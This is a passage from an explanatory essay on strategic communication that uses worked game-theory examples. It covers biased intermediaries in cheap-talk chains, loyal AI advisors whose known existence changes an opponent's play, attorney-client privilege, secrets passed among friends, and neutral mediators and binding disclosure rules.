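For example, suppose a school needs repairs that cost s, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1 million. The principal knows s but may speak only to a finance officer, who knows nothing else about the repairs and then sends a message to the school board. The board wants to grant s, the principal wants the grant to be s + b, and the officer wants it to be s + β, where β may be positive or negative. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the actual grant and the one they want, measured in millions of dollars.

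If the principal had a bias of $50,000 and could speak to the board directly, the best equilibrium would be the same three-interval one found for the patient and the doctor using Crawford and Sobel's model. The principal would say "small", "medium" or "large", and the board would grant about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000.

An officer who hears "small" expects a cost of $67,000 and wants a grant of $67,000 + β. Reporting "medium" would bring $300,000. The officer reports truthfully if β is at most half the gap between the two grants, or about $117,000. The same limit applies to an officer who wants smaller grants and might report "medium" as "small". With a bias beyond $117,000 in either direction, the three-word equilibrium fails. An equilibrium with two words, in which the board grants $200,000 or $700,000, holds up to a bias of $250,000. Beyond that, the officer can pass on no information.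 The board's expected loss is 0.016 with three words, 0.023 with two and 0.083 with none.

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada show in *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013) that this pattern holds for chains of any length, provided nobody in the chain randomizes. Such a chain can never convey more than direct talk. An officer who always treats the same report in the same way can only repeat, rename or merge the principal's words. The principal can therefore foresee which grant each word will bring, and faces the same choice as in a direct conversation. The order of the intermediaries doesn't matter, because each one separately compares the possible grants and decides whether to pass on the truth. Making any of them more biased can only reduce how much information gets through.

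### How distortion can help

These conclusions fail when an intermediary randomizes. Suppose the principal wants $333,000 more than the repairs cost, a bias of 1/3. That is above the limit of 1/4, so the principal can convey nothing by speaking to the board directly. The finance officer wants $111,000 less than the cost. The formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give the following equilibrium.

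The principal says "small" if the repairs cost less than $111,000 and "large" otherwise. The officer always passes "small" on to the board. On hearing "large", the officer passes it on with probability 27/32 and says "small" with probability 5/32. The board grants $333,000 after "small" and $556,000 after "large".

Each player is doing their best:

- The board hears "small" a quarter of the time. In 4 out of 9 of these cases the cost really is small and averages $56,000, and in the other 5 the officer has changed the message and the cost averages $556,000. The overall average is $333,000.
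- The officer, after hearing "large", expects a cost of $556,000 and wants a grant of $444,000. This is halfway between the two possible grants, so the officer is willing to randomize.
- A principal whose repairs cost exactly $111,000 wants $444,000 and is also indifferent. Those with larger costs prefer to say "large", and those with smaller costs prefer "small".

Without the officer, a principal who said "small" would get a grant of only $56,000, so no principal would say it. The officer's distortion puts some expensive repairs into the "small" category, so the board grants more after hearing the word, and a principal who needs little becomes willing to say it. The board learns less from each message than it would from an honest principal and an accurate officer, but the principal would not be honest with an accurate officer. The board's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.074. The principal's loss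 is always the board's plus b², so it falls by the same amount.

An equilibrium of this kind exists for any officer who wants between $56,000 and $167,000 less than the cost, though the gain falls to zero at both ends of that range.

### Choosing the right opponent

*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that, for any client bias b, some biased intermediary serves the third party as well as the best neutral mediator would. For squared losses and a secret equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the third party's loss under the best neutral mediator as b(1 − b)/3 for b up to 1/2. When b is above 1/2, no intermediary can help.

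A result in Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, explains where this limit comes from. For a class of games that includes this one, they show that the third party's payoff depends only on how well one extreme type of client does. In the school example, that type is a principal whose repairs cost nothing. When this principal's loss, L, falls by 3, the board's loss falls by 1. If the board hears nothing, it grants 1/2, so L is (1/2 − b)² and the board's loss is 1/12. Together these facts give

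board's loss = [L + b(1 − b)]/3.

L can't be negative, so the board's loss is at least b(1 − b)/3. It reaches this minimum when a principal who needs nothing receives exactly the grant they want, b. In the example with a bias of 1/3, that principal says "small" and receives $333,000.

Setting the smaller grant in Ambrus and colleagues' formulas equal to b gives the right officer for other biases. For b between 1/8 and 1/2, the officer should have a bias of −(1 − 2b)/3.

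| Principal's bias | Officer's bias | How often the officer turns "large" into "small" | Board's loss if the principal speaks directly | Board's loss through the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | −1/5 | 6% | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 1/4 | −1/6 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 1/3 | −1/9 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| 2/5 | −1/15 | 20% | 0.083 | 0.080 |

In every row, the officer is biased in the opposite direction from the principal, and the officer's bias needs to be smaller as the principal's grows. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* restates Ivanov's theorem with a range for the intermediary's bias, which always lies between −2b and 0. An officer whose bias lies between the board's and the principal's cannot improve on direct talk, though someone looking for a sympathetic person to put their case would naturally choose such an officer.

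The gain is largest when the principal's bias is around 1/4. When the bias is small, direct talk already does almost as well as possible. At a bias of 1/20, its loss is within 1 percent of the lowest possible. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* shows that at certain biases, such as 1/8 and 1/18, direct talk does exactly as well as the best neutral mediator.

A real officer is unlikely to change a message exactly 5 times in 32. Ambrus and colleagues reply that nobody has to randomize if the others are slightly unsure of the officer's bias. If the bias varies a little around −$111,000, officers with a slightly more negative bias always change "large" to "small", and the rest never do. The board and the principal can't tell which kind of officer they have, so the effect is almost the same as if the officer randomized.

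It also matters how the principal's bias varies with the cost of repairs. Suppose the principal wants 20 percent more than the repairs cost, instead of a fixed extra amount. Then a principal who needs no repairs wants no money, and so agrees with the board. Alonso and Rantakari show that in such cases a single direct message does as well as any mediation. Here the principal can divide the scale into infinitely many intervals, each about 42 percent as long as the one above it, and the board's loss is 0.018.

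### Intermediaries who lean the same way

An intermediary who is biased in the same direction as the client can sometimes help too. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, give an example in which the intermediary may be more biased than the client, and only the intermediary knows whether it is.

Suppose a school needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 classrooms repaired, with equal probability, and the principal always wants 0.6 more than the school needs. If the principal spoke directly to the board, then in the best equilibrium the principal would reveal only whether the school needs any repairs, and the board's loss would be 0.5. The board could not trust the principal to distinguish 0 from 1, because when the school needs 0 the principal wants 0.6, and a grant of 1 is closer to that than a grant of 0 is.

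Now the principal reports to the board through an officer. With probability 0.9 the officer wants what the board wants and passes on the truth. Otherwise the officer wants 1 more classroom than the school needs, and reports a need of 0 as "1" and a need of 1 as "2 or 3". The board allows for this and grants 0 classrooms after "0", 0.9 after "1" and 2.43 after "2 or 3".

A principal who needs nothing could still claim to need 1, but there is now a 10 percent risk that the officer inflates the claim and the board grants 2.43, far more than the principal wants. Under squared losses, the principal's expected loss is 0.33 from telling the truth and 0.42 from lying, so the principal tells the truth and the board's loss falls to 0.20. The distortion deters exaggeration because the principal would dislike getting far too much, so it would not deter a principal who always wanted more money.

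Mechtenberg and Münster find that, in their setting, this kind of intermediary helps only if the principal could already convey something directly. Once the principal's bias exceeds 1, direct talk conveys nothing and the intermediary adds nothing. This result is weaker than Ivanov's, where an intermediary with the opposite bias helps even when direct talk is useless. *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (Ivanov 2014) gives a simple condition for identifying such cases.

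Two very biased intermediaries can also do better side by side than either could alone. In an example from Ambrus and colleagues' appendix, the client's bias is 0.1 and each intermediary's is 0.8. In the school example, the principal would say "small" or "large" and the board would grant $150,000 or $650,000. Neither officer, acting alone, would pass on "small", because each wants $800,000 more than the repairs cost. But if the principal tells both officers, the board can grant nothing when the officers' messages differ. An officer who changes "small" to "large" then gets the school nothing instead of $150,000, so both pass on the truth.

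As with the inventor and the consultant, this holds only while the officers cannot talk to each other beforehand. If they could, they would agree to say "large" every time, and the board would have no reason to listen to them.

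## Deciding who should know of the consultation and what may be repeated

The finance officers helped or hurt the principal through what they told the board. A client can also lose by consulting an advisor who tells the third party nothing, if the third party knows about the consultation and acts differently because of it.

### A loyal advisor and an opponent who expects the advice

Mattsson and colleagues show this with a defender and an attacker. The state is equally likely to be A or B. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell below lists the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

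| Defender | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the state declines, because guessing would lose 10 half the time. The attacker foresees this and plays R, so the defender gets 3.

Now suppose the defender has an AI advisor that knows the state, wants whatever the defender wants, and can speak to the defender in private. A defender who knows the state should guess, which gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1 against L and 4 instead of 3 against R. The attacker knows about the advisor, expects a correct guess and plays L, so the defender gets 2.

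The attacker has learned nothing about the state, and neither the defender nor the advisor has made a mistake. The advisor can't help by keeping quiet, because the attacker would still play L and the defender would get 1. But if the attacker had never heard of the advisor, he would have played R and the defender would have got 4. The private conversation raises the defender's payoff by 1 if the attacker is unaware of it, but lowers the payoff by 1 if he expects it.

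If the state is A when the client's secret matches what the advisor knows, and B otherwise, the game becomes one about confiding, as with the inventor's design and the market. The client can then gain by telling the advisor the secret, but can lose if the opponent finds out that they talked.

In the game with strong and weak defenders, an advisor who could publicly prove strength lowered the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5, because the attacker then took silence as a sign of weakness. The advisor causes this loss only if strong defenders could not prove their strength themselves. If they could, they would already have done so, and the average would have been −3.5 without an advisor. Clients who benefit from an opponent's doubt should therefore be wary of an advisor who can publicly prove private facts that the clients could not prove themselves.

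Here too the harm comes from what the attacker expects. An attacker who didn't know the advisor existed would respond to silence with a minor attack, as before. Strong defenders would prove their strength and get 3, weak ones would get 2, and the average would rise to 2.5.

### How much suspicion a client can afford

Most opponents know that a consultation is possible but are not certain that one has occurred. Suppose a share q of defenders have an informed advisor, and the attacker knows q but not which defenders have one.

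In the guessing game, L gives the attacker an average payoff of q and R gives him 1 − q, so he plays R as long as q is at most 1/2. In the strength game, a major attack gives him a payoff 1 higher than a minor one against a weak defender and 3 lower against a strong one, so he chooses the minor attack if at least a quarter of silent defenders are strong. By Bayes' rule that share is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is at least 1/4 when q is at most 2/3.

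| Share of defenders with an advisor (q) | Average payoff, guessing game | Average payoff, strength game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 2.13 |
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | −3.88 |
| 1 | 2 | −3.50 |

Consultations raise a player's payoff when they are occasional, as they were for the inventors who sometimes conferred with the consultant, but not when they are routine. In the strength game, the defender's average payoff is lowest when q is just above 2/3, because some strong defenders then have no advisor to prove their strength and suffer the major attack along with weak ones.

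Defenders in the guessing game can't keep q low by resolving to consult rarely. Advice is worth 1 to a defender whichever move the attacker makes, so any defender who can get it free will take it, and an attacker who understands this will assume that every defender has taken it. If the advisor charged more than 1, no defender would pay, the attacker would know it, and every defender would get 3 instead of the 2 that free advice brings.

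This gives power to outsiders who hold information. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven" who takes no part in a game but knows something relevant to it, and characterize the outcomes he can bring about by what he tells the players. In the guessing game, the defender would pay to keep the maven away, but once the attacker expects the maven to talk, the defender would pay up to 1 to hear him.

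### Why information that others do not expect cannot hurt

An older result seems to contradict this. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, shows that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The usual way of showing that information hurts is to compare the equilibria of two separate games. Neyman argues that the informed and the uninformed player should instead both appear as possibilities within one larger game.

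In the game where a share q of defenders have advisors, the attacker can't tell the two sorts of defender apart and treats them alike, so a defender with an advisor can always do what one without an advisor would do. When q is 0.25, a defender with an advisor gets 4 and one without gets 3. When q is 0.75, they get 2 and 1. Having an advisor raises a defender's payoff by 1 in both cases, but the rise in q lowers every defender's payoff by 2, including those who consulted nobody.

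Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Neyman keeps the other players' expectations the same, while Mattsson and colleagues let the attacker's expectations change when the advisor arrives. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, sums up Neyman's result: if the other players are unaware that a player has information, it can only help her. For a client with a loyal and discreet advisor, the condition is that the third party would act the same way whether or not the client had confided.

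An unaware third party meets this condition, but secrecy isn't always necessary. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information never harms the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows the player has it. In such a game, a player can guarantee the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, so a better-informed player can keep using the old strategy and get at least as much.

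In the guessing game, an uninformed defender can guarantee only 1. The defender's other 2 points depended on the attacker playing R, and he had his own reasons for playing it. Advice raised the guaranteed payoff to 2 but removed those reasons. A client considering a consultation that others will hear about should therefore ask how much of the current payoff depends on someone else choosing to be lenient.

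Gossner (2010) proves in *Ability and knowledge* that having more information is formally equivalent to having more strategies. More information can therefore be a burden, just as an extra option can. Customers will press a manager who has the authority to give discounts, while a shop assistant who lacks it can refuse without an argument. Others can likewise press a client whom they know to be well advised.

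### Secret and known information when beliefs differ

Advice can also hurt when the players start from different beliefs. *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information* (Teneketzis and Castanon, 1987) distinguishes "private" information, which the other player knows someone has, from "secret" information, which the other player doesn't suspect. The following payoffs fit the paper's conditions. Two firms each choose technology 1 or 2, and the market favors one of the technologies.

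| A firm's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the market favors 1 | Payoff if the market favors 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The market is equally likely to favor 1 or 2, but firm X thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it favors 1, and firm Y thinks it more likely favors 2. Each wrongly assumes that the other shares its belief. With no advice, X chooses 1 and Y chooses 2, and Y's average payoff is 8.

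If Y secretly learns which technology the market favors, X still chooses 1, and Y can match the market and get 10 every time. If X knows that Y has learned this, X expects Y to choose correctly, so technology 1 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to X and technology 2 is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4. X switches to 2 and Y gets 7, which is less than Y gets with no advice. X's average payoff rises from 3.5 to 6.5, although X has learned nothing about the market.

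Teneketzis and Castanon show that an uninformed player never gains this way in such games if both players start with the same beliefs. A client whose opponent has misjudged the situation should consider, before confiding, whether news of the consultation would make the opponent more careful.

### An investor who was ready to accept

Silence is riskier for an inventor whose project the investor would accept without evidence, as when design and market match 70 percent of the time. That inventor gets a payoff of 1 by confiding in nobody.

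If the investor hears that the consultant has seen the design, and expects the consultant to prove every match, the investor takes silence to mean a mismatch and accepts only proven matches. The inventor's average payoff then falls to 0.7. If the investor never hears of the conversation, the inventor still gets 1.

A little suspicion is enough to do the damage. Suppose the investor thinks that a share q of inventors have confided. Among silent projects, matches make up 0.7(1 − q) and mismatches 0.3. The investor needs at least two matches for every mismatch, which requires q to be at most 1/7. Above that, the investor rejects every silent project, and an inventor who confided in nobody gets 0. That inventor would then do better to confide.

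There is also an equilibrium in which the consultant never shows anything and the investor accepts every project, since the consultant gains nothing by proving a match if the project will be accepted anyway. This equilibrium is fragile because, if there is any chance that the investor will turn down an unproven project, the consultant does better to prove the matches, and silence then suggests again that the project is not a match.

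### Advice that the opponent can hear

In other cases it does no harm for the opponent to know of the consultation, and the only danger is in what the advisor repeats. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, two players each search one of two places for treasure that is equally likely to be in either. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

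Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If an advisor privately tells one player where the treasure is, the rival still has to guess. Half the time they split it and half the time the informed player takes it all, so the informed player averages 3/4. It doesn't matter whether the rival knows about the advisor, because the rival can do no better than guess. But if the advisor tells both players, both go to the right place and each gets 1/2.

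A client whose advisor can speak only in public may still gain if the advisor reveals only part of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states. In states A and B, only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in C and D, only the attacker's does. The player whose choice matters wins if they know the state. With no advice, the defender wins half the time. With full public disclosure, the defender wins in A and B and loses in C and D, which is also half the time.

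Suppose instead that the advisor names the state when it is A or B and otherwise says only that it is C or D. The defender wins every time in A and B. In C and D the attacker has to guess, so the defender wins half the time, and the average is 3/4. The advisor has no reason to break this pattern, since naming C or D could only help the attacker. Finding the best partial disclosure is harder in larger games. It is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games, so no known method solves every case quickly.

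An opponent can also learn from a recommendation that contains no facts. For instance, a guard watches one of two shops and a thief robs one of them. The thief takes 3 from the large shop or 1 from the small one if it is unguarded, and nothing otherwise. The guard's best plan is to watch the large shop three times in four. A thief who hears this plan knows that the guard uses both options, so he can find his own best plan by making the guard's average loss the same for each. If he robs the large shop with probability r, the guard loses 1 − r on average by watching the large shop and 3r by watching the small one, so r is 1/4.

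With two shops, the thief hardly needs the hint. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones the best plan uses. The advice reveals them, leaving the attacker only a set of linear equations to solve. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in almost all zero-sum games, public advice that always lets the defender compute its best plan also lets an attacker with at least the defender's computing ability compute his own. They suggest vetting users, encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it, or asking questions that a genuine defender could answer easily. An attacker who can easily imitate a defender may pass such tests.

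### What the law lets a lawyer keep back

Attorney-client privilege stops the other side from asking a lawyer what the client said, but it does not cover the underlying facts, so the other side can still question the client about them.

Allen and colleagues argue that attorney-client privilege works only because it makes the truth harder for the opponent to find. Otherwise, clients would have no more reason to confide in a lawyer than they would without the privilege. The opponent can't question the lawyer and must instead question a client whom the lawyer has prepared. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which lawyers who handle large cases reported that, in about 30 percent of the cases they had tried to completion, they still held arguably significant information, some of it privileged, that another party had not discovered.

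Suppose a driver must pay $100,000 if the other side can prove that he ran a red light, and there is a 40 percent chance of this if he tells nobody. If he tells his lawyer the whole story, the lawyer has a one in four chance of finding an honest defense that defeats the claim anyway.

| | Chance that the other side can prove it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| The driver tells nobody | 40% | $40,000 |
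| The driver tells a lawyer, with privilege | 40% | $30,000 |
| The driver tells a lawyer, without privilege | 90% | $67,500 |

Confiding saves the driver $10,000 if the conversation is privileged. If it isn't, confiding costs $27,500 more than silence, and it would make sense only if the chance of an honest defense were above 55 percent.

Critics have long held that this protection helps the wrong people. Bentham dismissed the worry that clients could not safely confide without it: "Not with safety? So much the better." The legal scholar Edmund Morgan argued in 1942 that the privilege protects only perjurers, because a client who tells the lawyer and the court the same thing has nothing to hide. Allen and colleagues reply that Morgan had the average client in mind, but the privilege matters for clients undecided about mentioning a damaging fact. For example, a client who admits to a lawyer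 that an agreement was only oral may learn that it is enforceable, and so have no need to invent a lost document.

Allen and colleagues use the limits of this argument to explain when courts refuse the privilege. A creditor who only wants repayment usually has no legal claim that depends on an embarrassing fact, and would speak freely without the privilege. Their theory predicts no protection when a lawyer could not possibly use a confidence to build such a claim and even a fairly ignorant client would know it. They accept that the privilege might also make some dishonest defenses easier. If it does, its value depends on which kind of lie it affects more.

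A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects what the lawyer produces in preparing for a lawsuit. Lawyers often cannot look for helpful facts without also turning up harmful ones. Suppose a witness has a 60 percent chance of helping the client by 10 and a 40 percent chance of saying something that would hurt the client by 20 if the other side got the notes. The interview has an expected payoff of 6 if the notes are protected, but 6 − 8 = −2 if the other side can get them, in which case the lawyer won't hold it.

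Lawyers also have an ethical duty of confidentiality. Without it, a lawyer could demand payment for keeping a client's secret.

### When a friend will pass a secret on

A client who confides in a friend has no privilege and must rely on the friend's own reasons for keeping quiet, which depend on the friend's other friends. Persson, Roketskiy and Lee (2021), in *Circles of Trust*, model a secret that loses value as it spreads, such as a tip about a job opening. In their simplest version, each person who knows the secret loses 1 for every person who knows it and gains b for each of their own friends who knows it.

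Suppose b is 2.5 and the people involved form a chain, each a friend only of the next, with the secret starting at one end. Telling a friend is worthwhile if at most two people, including the friend, learn the secret as a result.

| People in the chain | People who end up knowing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 |

In a chain of four, the first person keeps quiet. The friend would tell the next person, who would tell the last, so the first person would gain 2.5 from confiding but lose 3 from three more people knowing. In a chain of five, the first person can confide, because the friend is in the same position as the first person in a chain of four and will keep quiet. The friend does so only because the next person would pass the secret on. In any chain, the secret stops spreading once the number of people who don't know it is zero or a multiple of the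 next whole number above b, which here is 3.

A confidant may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation. Suppose b is 1.4 and Ann has a secret. Her only friend is Bob, who is also friends with Carl. If Ann tells Bob, he will tell Carl, because he gains 1.4 and loses only 1. Ann would gain 1.4 from Bob's knowing but lose 2, so she tells nobody.

If Ann has another friend, Dora, nothing would stop Ann from telling her once Bob told Carl. Bob would then gain 1.4 but lose 2, so he keeps the secret, and Ann can safely confide in him. Ann doesn't tell Dora, because Bob could respond by telling Carl. If Bob had no friend to tell, Ann would tell both him and Dora.

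Stronger friendships don't always make a secret safer. Persson and colleagues give an example in which each additional informed friend adds less to a person's payoff than the one before. When two confidants become friends with each other, each is less eager to tell an outside friend. Their threat to do so no longer restrains the person who told them, and that person tells someone else. Both confidants would have preferred not to become friends.

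These predictions assume that everyone sees who has told whom and understands the whole network. Persson and colleagues call these "heroic assumptions", though they consider the first more plausible when the information is a trade skill than when it is a stock tip. The threat of retaliation does little to protect a client who would never find out about a leak.

### Facts and preferences

A client can also choose which part of a secret to let an advisor repeat. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, consider two managers who report to each other through an AI assistant and then each decide how much to change their region's level of activity. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease, and has a private preference for a stronger or weaker change than the firm wants. The assistant knows a company-wide forecast of how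 large the changes should be, and the firm decides how much of the forecast to reveal before the managers report.

In the basic version, the assistant forwards every report unchanged, so the managers decide what it repeats. They can report the fact alone or the fact and their preference, and nobody can check either. They want to follow their own preferences but also to stay close to each other. They and the firm put weight γ, between 0 and 1, on staying close.

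Reporting the local facts honestly is an equilibrium as long as both kinds of manager want to move in the direction those facts call for. Whether reporting preferences honestly is also an equilibrium depends on the forecast. Suppose γ is 0.2, and that a keen manager wants a change equal to the forecast plus 1 and a cautious manager wants the forecast minus 1, both in the direction local conditions call for. A manager's colleague responds by moving one-sixth of the way towards what they think the manager wants. The manager does best when this response is as close as possible to the change they want, so a cautious manager may pretend to be keen.

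| Forecast | What a cautious manager wants | Colleague's response to the truth | Colleague's response to exaggeration | Better for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.35 | The truth |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | Exaggeration |

The dividing line is a forecast of 1.2. Below it, exaggerating overshoots by so much that the cautious manager prefers to be honest.

Honest reports of preferences don't always help the firm. Managers who know each other's preferences can predict each other better, but they also accommodate wishes that the firm doesn't share. Sinchaisri and Wang find that the harm from accommodation outweighs the benefit of better prediction when γ is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If each kind of manager is equally likely, honest reports of preferences lower the firm's expected loss by 0.012 when γ is 0.2 and raise it by about 0.03 when γ is 0.6. When γ is 0.6,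 the firm does best to reveal the whole forecast and have the managers report only facts.

When γ is low, the firm may withhold part of the forecast so that managers stay honest. If forecasts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.01 and 1.35, its best policy for any forecast between about 1.10 and 1.30 is to announce only that range. The average in the range is 1.2, so cautious managers still tell the truth. Above 1.30, the firm reveals the forecast and the managers stop revealing their preferences.

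Compared with exchanging reports and having no forecast, this policy lowers the firm's expected loss by 0.0026 and raises each manager's by 0.0046. The managers lose because they value being accommodated more than the firm values accommodating them. The amounts are small, but the example shows that people can have good reason to refuse an assistant that never misreports what they say. If the firm needs the managers' consent, it can hide more of the forecast, so that they keep reporting their preferences in more cases. Sinchaisri and Wang also find that releasing the forecast after the managers report can keep them honest about facts when releasing it earlier would not.

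An investor who can only accept or reject has less to fear from public information that arrives before an informed advisor speaks. Whitmeyer finds that such information never leaves the listener worse off if the listener has only two actions, the speaker uses cheap talk, and the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for the listener. With three or more possible states and three or more actions, early information can leave the listener worse off.

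Whether a client should let an advisor repeat a preference also depends on what the hearer will do with it. The managers gain because a colleague who knows what they want moves towards it, whereas a seller who learns the most a buyer would pay moves the price towards that limit. The buyer's agent can safely tell the seller which model the buyer needs but should not reveal the limit.

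## Choosing a neutral mediator or a binding disclosure rule instead

A buyer can protect a price limit by not telling the agent. A client who needs someone to use the secret can instead settle in advance how it will affect what the third party hears. A binding disclosure rule does this using the facts themselves, while a neutral mediator must rely on people's reports, which may be false.

### Truth-telling and obedience

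Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges worked out the theory of neutral mediators in the 1980s. *The Value of Mediated Communication* (Salamanca Lugo, 2016) describes the simplest version. The client learns the secret and reports it, truly or falsely, to the mediator in confidence. The mediator picks a recommendation at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and sends it to the third party, who is free to ignore it.

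Let p(k) be the probability that the secret is k, and δ(j|k) the probability that the mediator recommends action j after a report of k. Let a(j,k) and b(j,k) be the payoffs of the client and the third party. The client tells the truth if, for every true secret k and every false one k′,

Σ_j δ(j|k) a(j,k) ≥ Σ_j δ(j|k′) a(j,k).

The third party obeys if, for every recommendation j and every other action i,

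Σ_k p(k) δ(j|k) b(j,k) ≥ Σ_k p(k) δ(j|k) b(i,k).

Game theorists call a rule that satisfies both conditions a communication equilibrium. By the revelation principle, which Myerson and Forges proved, any outcome the players could reach through a longer or more complicated conversation is also the outcome of some such rule. Checking these inequalities is therefore enough to find out whether any conversation could help a client. The inequalities are linear in δ, so standard software can find the best rule.

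The truth-telling condition is easier to meet with a mediator than in direct talk. In direct talk, a client who randomizes between two messages must be indifferent between them, or else would always send the better one. When the mediator randomizes instead, the client only has to prefer the odds that follow an honest report to the odds that follow a lie.

### How noise protects a client

*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely secrets and five actions. Each cell lists the client's payoff, then the third party's.

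| Secret | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 | 2, 7 |
| s2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 | 2, 7 |

A third party who knows nothing about the secret chooses a5, and the client gets 2. If the third party knew the secret was s1, it would choose a1, which gives the client nothing. The client does best when the third party believes the probability of s1 is between 60 and 80 percent, because it then chooses a3.

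The client can't achieve this by talking. Suppose the client promised to name the true secret two times in three and the false one otherwise. If the third party believed the promise, the client would get 5 by naming the true secret and 3 by naming the false one, so the client would always name the true one. The third party would then know the secret, and the client would be back to 0. The client gets at most 2 in any equilibrium of direct talk.

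A mediator can keep the promise for the client. The mediator passes the report on with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends one of the two messages at random, so the message matches the report with probability 2/3. A client who reports honestly gets 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 3 = 4.33, and one who lies gets 3.67. The third party's payoff rises from 7 to 7.33.

A more accurate mediator would be better for both the client and the third party, up to a point. If the message matched the report 80 percent of the time, the client would get 4.6 and the third party 8. With any greater accuracy, the third party would choose a1 or a2, the client would get at most 0.2 from honesty, and the client would do better by lying. No binding rule could give the client more than 4.6 either, because no belief the third party might hold gives the client a higher expected payoff.

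A die can replace the mediator, as in a method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for asking people about tax evasion, drug use or theft. Each person rolls a die that nobody else can see, answers "Do you have the embarrassing trait?" on a roll of 1 to 4, and answers "Do you lack it?" on a 5 or 6. Someone with the trait then says yes two times in three, and someone without it one time in three, so a yes proves little about the person. The survey can still estimate how common the trait is in the group. If 40 percent say yes, the estimated share with the trait is 20 percent, because 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4.

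Blume and colleagues also recall Myerson's example of a messenger pigeon that gets lost half the time. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether one was lost or none was sent, so the sender can convey something useful with unreliable pigeons but not with reliable ones.

### The inventor's best case

Suppose the inventor confides in a consultant who must recommend every match and toss a coin to decide whether to recommend a mismatch. The investor hears a recommendation 3/4 of the time. A recommended project is a match with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is just enough for the investor to accept. The inventor gets 3/4, compared with 1/2 from a consultant who proves matches.

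No arrangement can give the inventor more. Let x be the share of matches that the investor ends up accepting, and y the share of mismatches. Matches and mismatches are equally likely, so the investor's average payoff is x/2 − 2 × y/2 = x/2 − y. It cannot be negative, because the investor could always reject. So y is at most x/2, and the inventor's payoff satisfies

(x + y)/2 ≤ (x + x/2)/2 = 3x/4 ≤ 3/4.

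The proof does not depend on who speaks to whom, so it covers every conversation, mediator and disclosure rule, as long as half of all projects are matches.

The consultant could instead recommend every project except a type 1 design in a type 0 market. This rule needs no coin and also excludes half of the mismatches. But if the consultant has to rely on the inventor to report the design type, every inventor will claim type 0, the consultant will recommend every project, and the investor will ignore the recommendations. Under the coin rule, the inventor gets 3/4 whatever they claim, so they have no reason to lie.

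A binding rule also keeps the design hidden, since the investor hears only whether the consultant recommends the project. An inventor who loses k if the investor learns the design still gets 3/4, instead of the (1 − k)/2 available through a consultant with proof.

The rule is hard to enforce. When the coin toss requires holding back a mismatch, the consultant gets 0 by obeying and 1 by recommending the project anyway. The investor can't see the coin but can check a long record of recommendations. About a third of recommended projects should fail under the rule, so if half of them do, the consultant is recommending everything.

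### A mediator who hears both sides separately

The inventor can get a payoff of 3/4 without confiding in the consultant, even if neither can prove what they report. The inventor reports the design to a neutral mediator, and the consultant separately reports what the market will adopt. The mediator recommends acceptance whenever the two reports name the same type, and half the time when they differ.

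The mediator recommends the project whenever the reports agree and half the time when they disagree. An inventor who doesn't know the market thinks the reports are equally likely to agree or disagree, so the chance of a recommendation is 3/4 whichever type the inventor reports. The same is true of the consultant. After a recommendation, the investor puts the chance of a match at 2/3 and accepts.

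Like occasional secret conversations between inventors and consultants, the mediator's coin flip lets some mismatches pass as matches. But the mediator can keep the share of these mismatches fixed, while inventors had a reason to confer more and more often.

The inventor earns the same from honesty as from lying here, so this payoff alone gives no reason to tell the truth. But a lie makes matches look like mismatches, which lowers the share of accepted projects that are matches from 2/3 to 1/3. An inventor who earns even a small royalty on successful products, or a consultant who loses even a little reputation from failures, therefore strictly prefers the truth.

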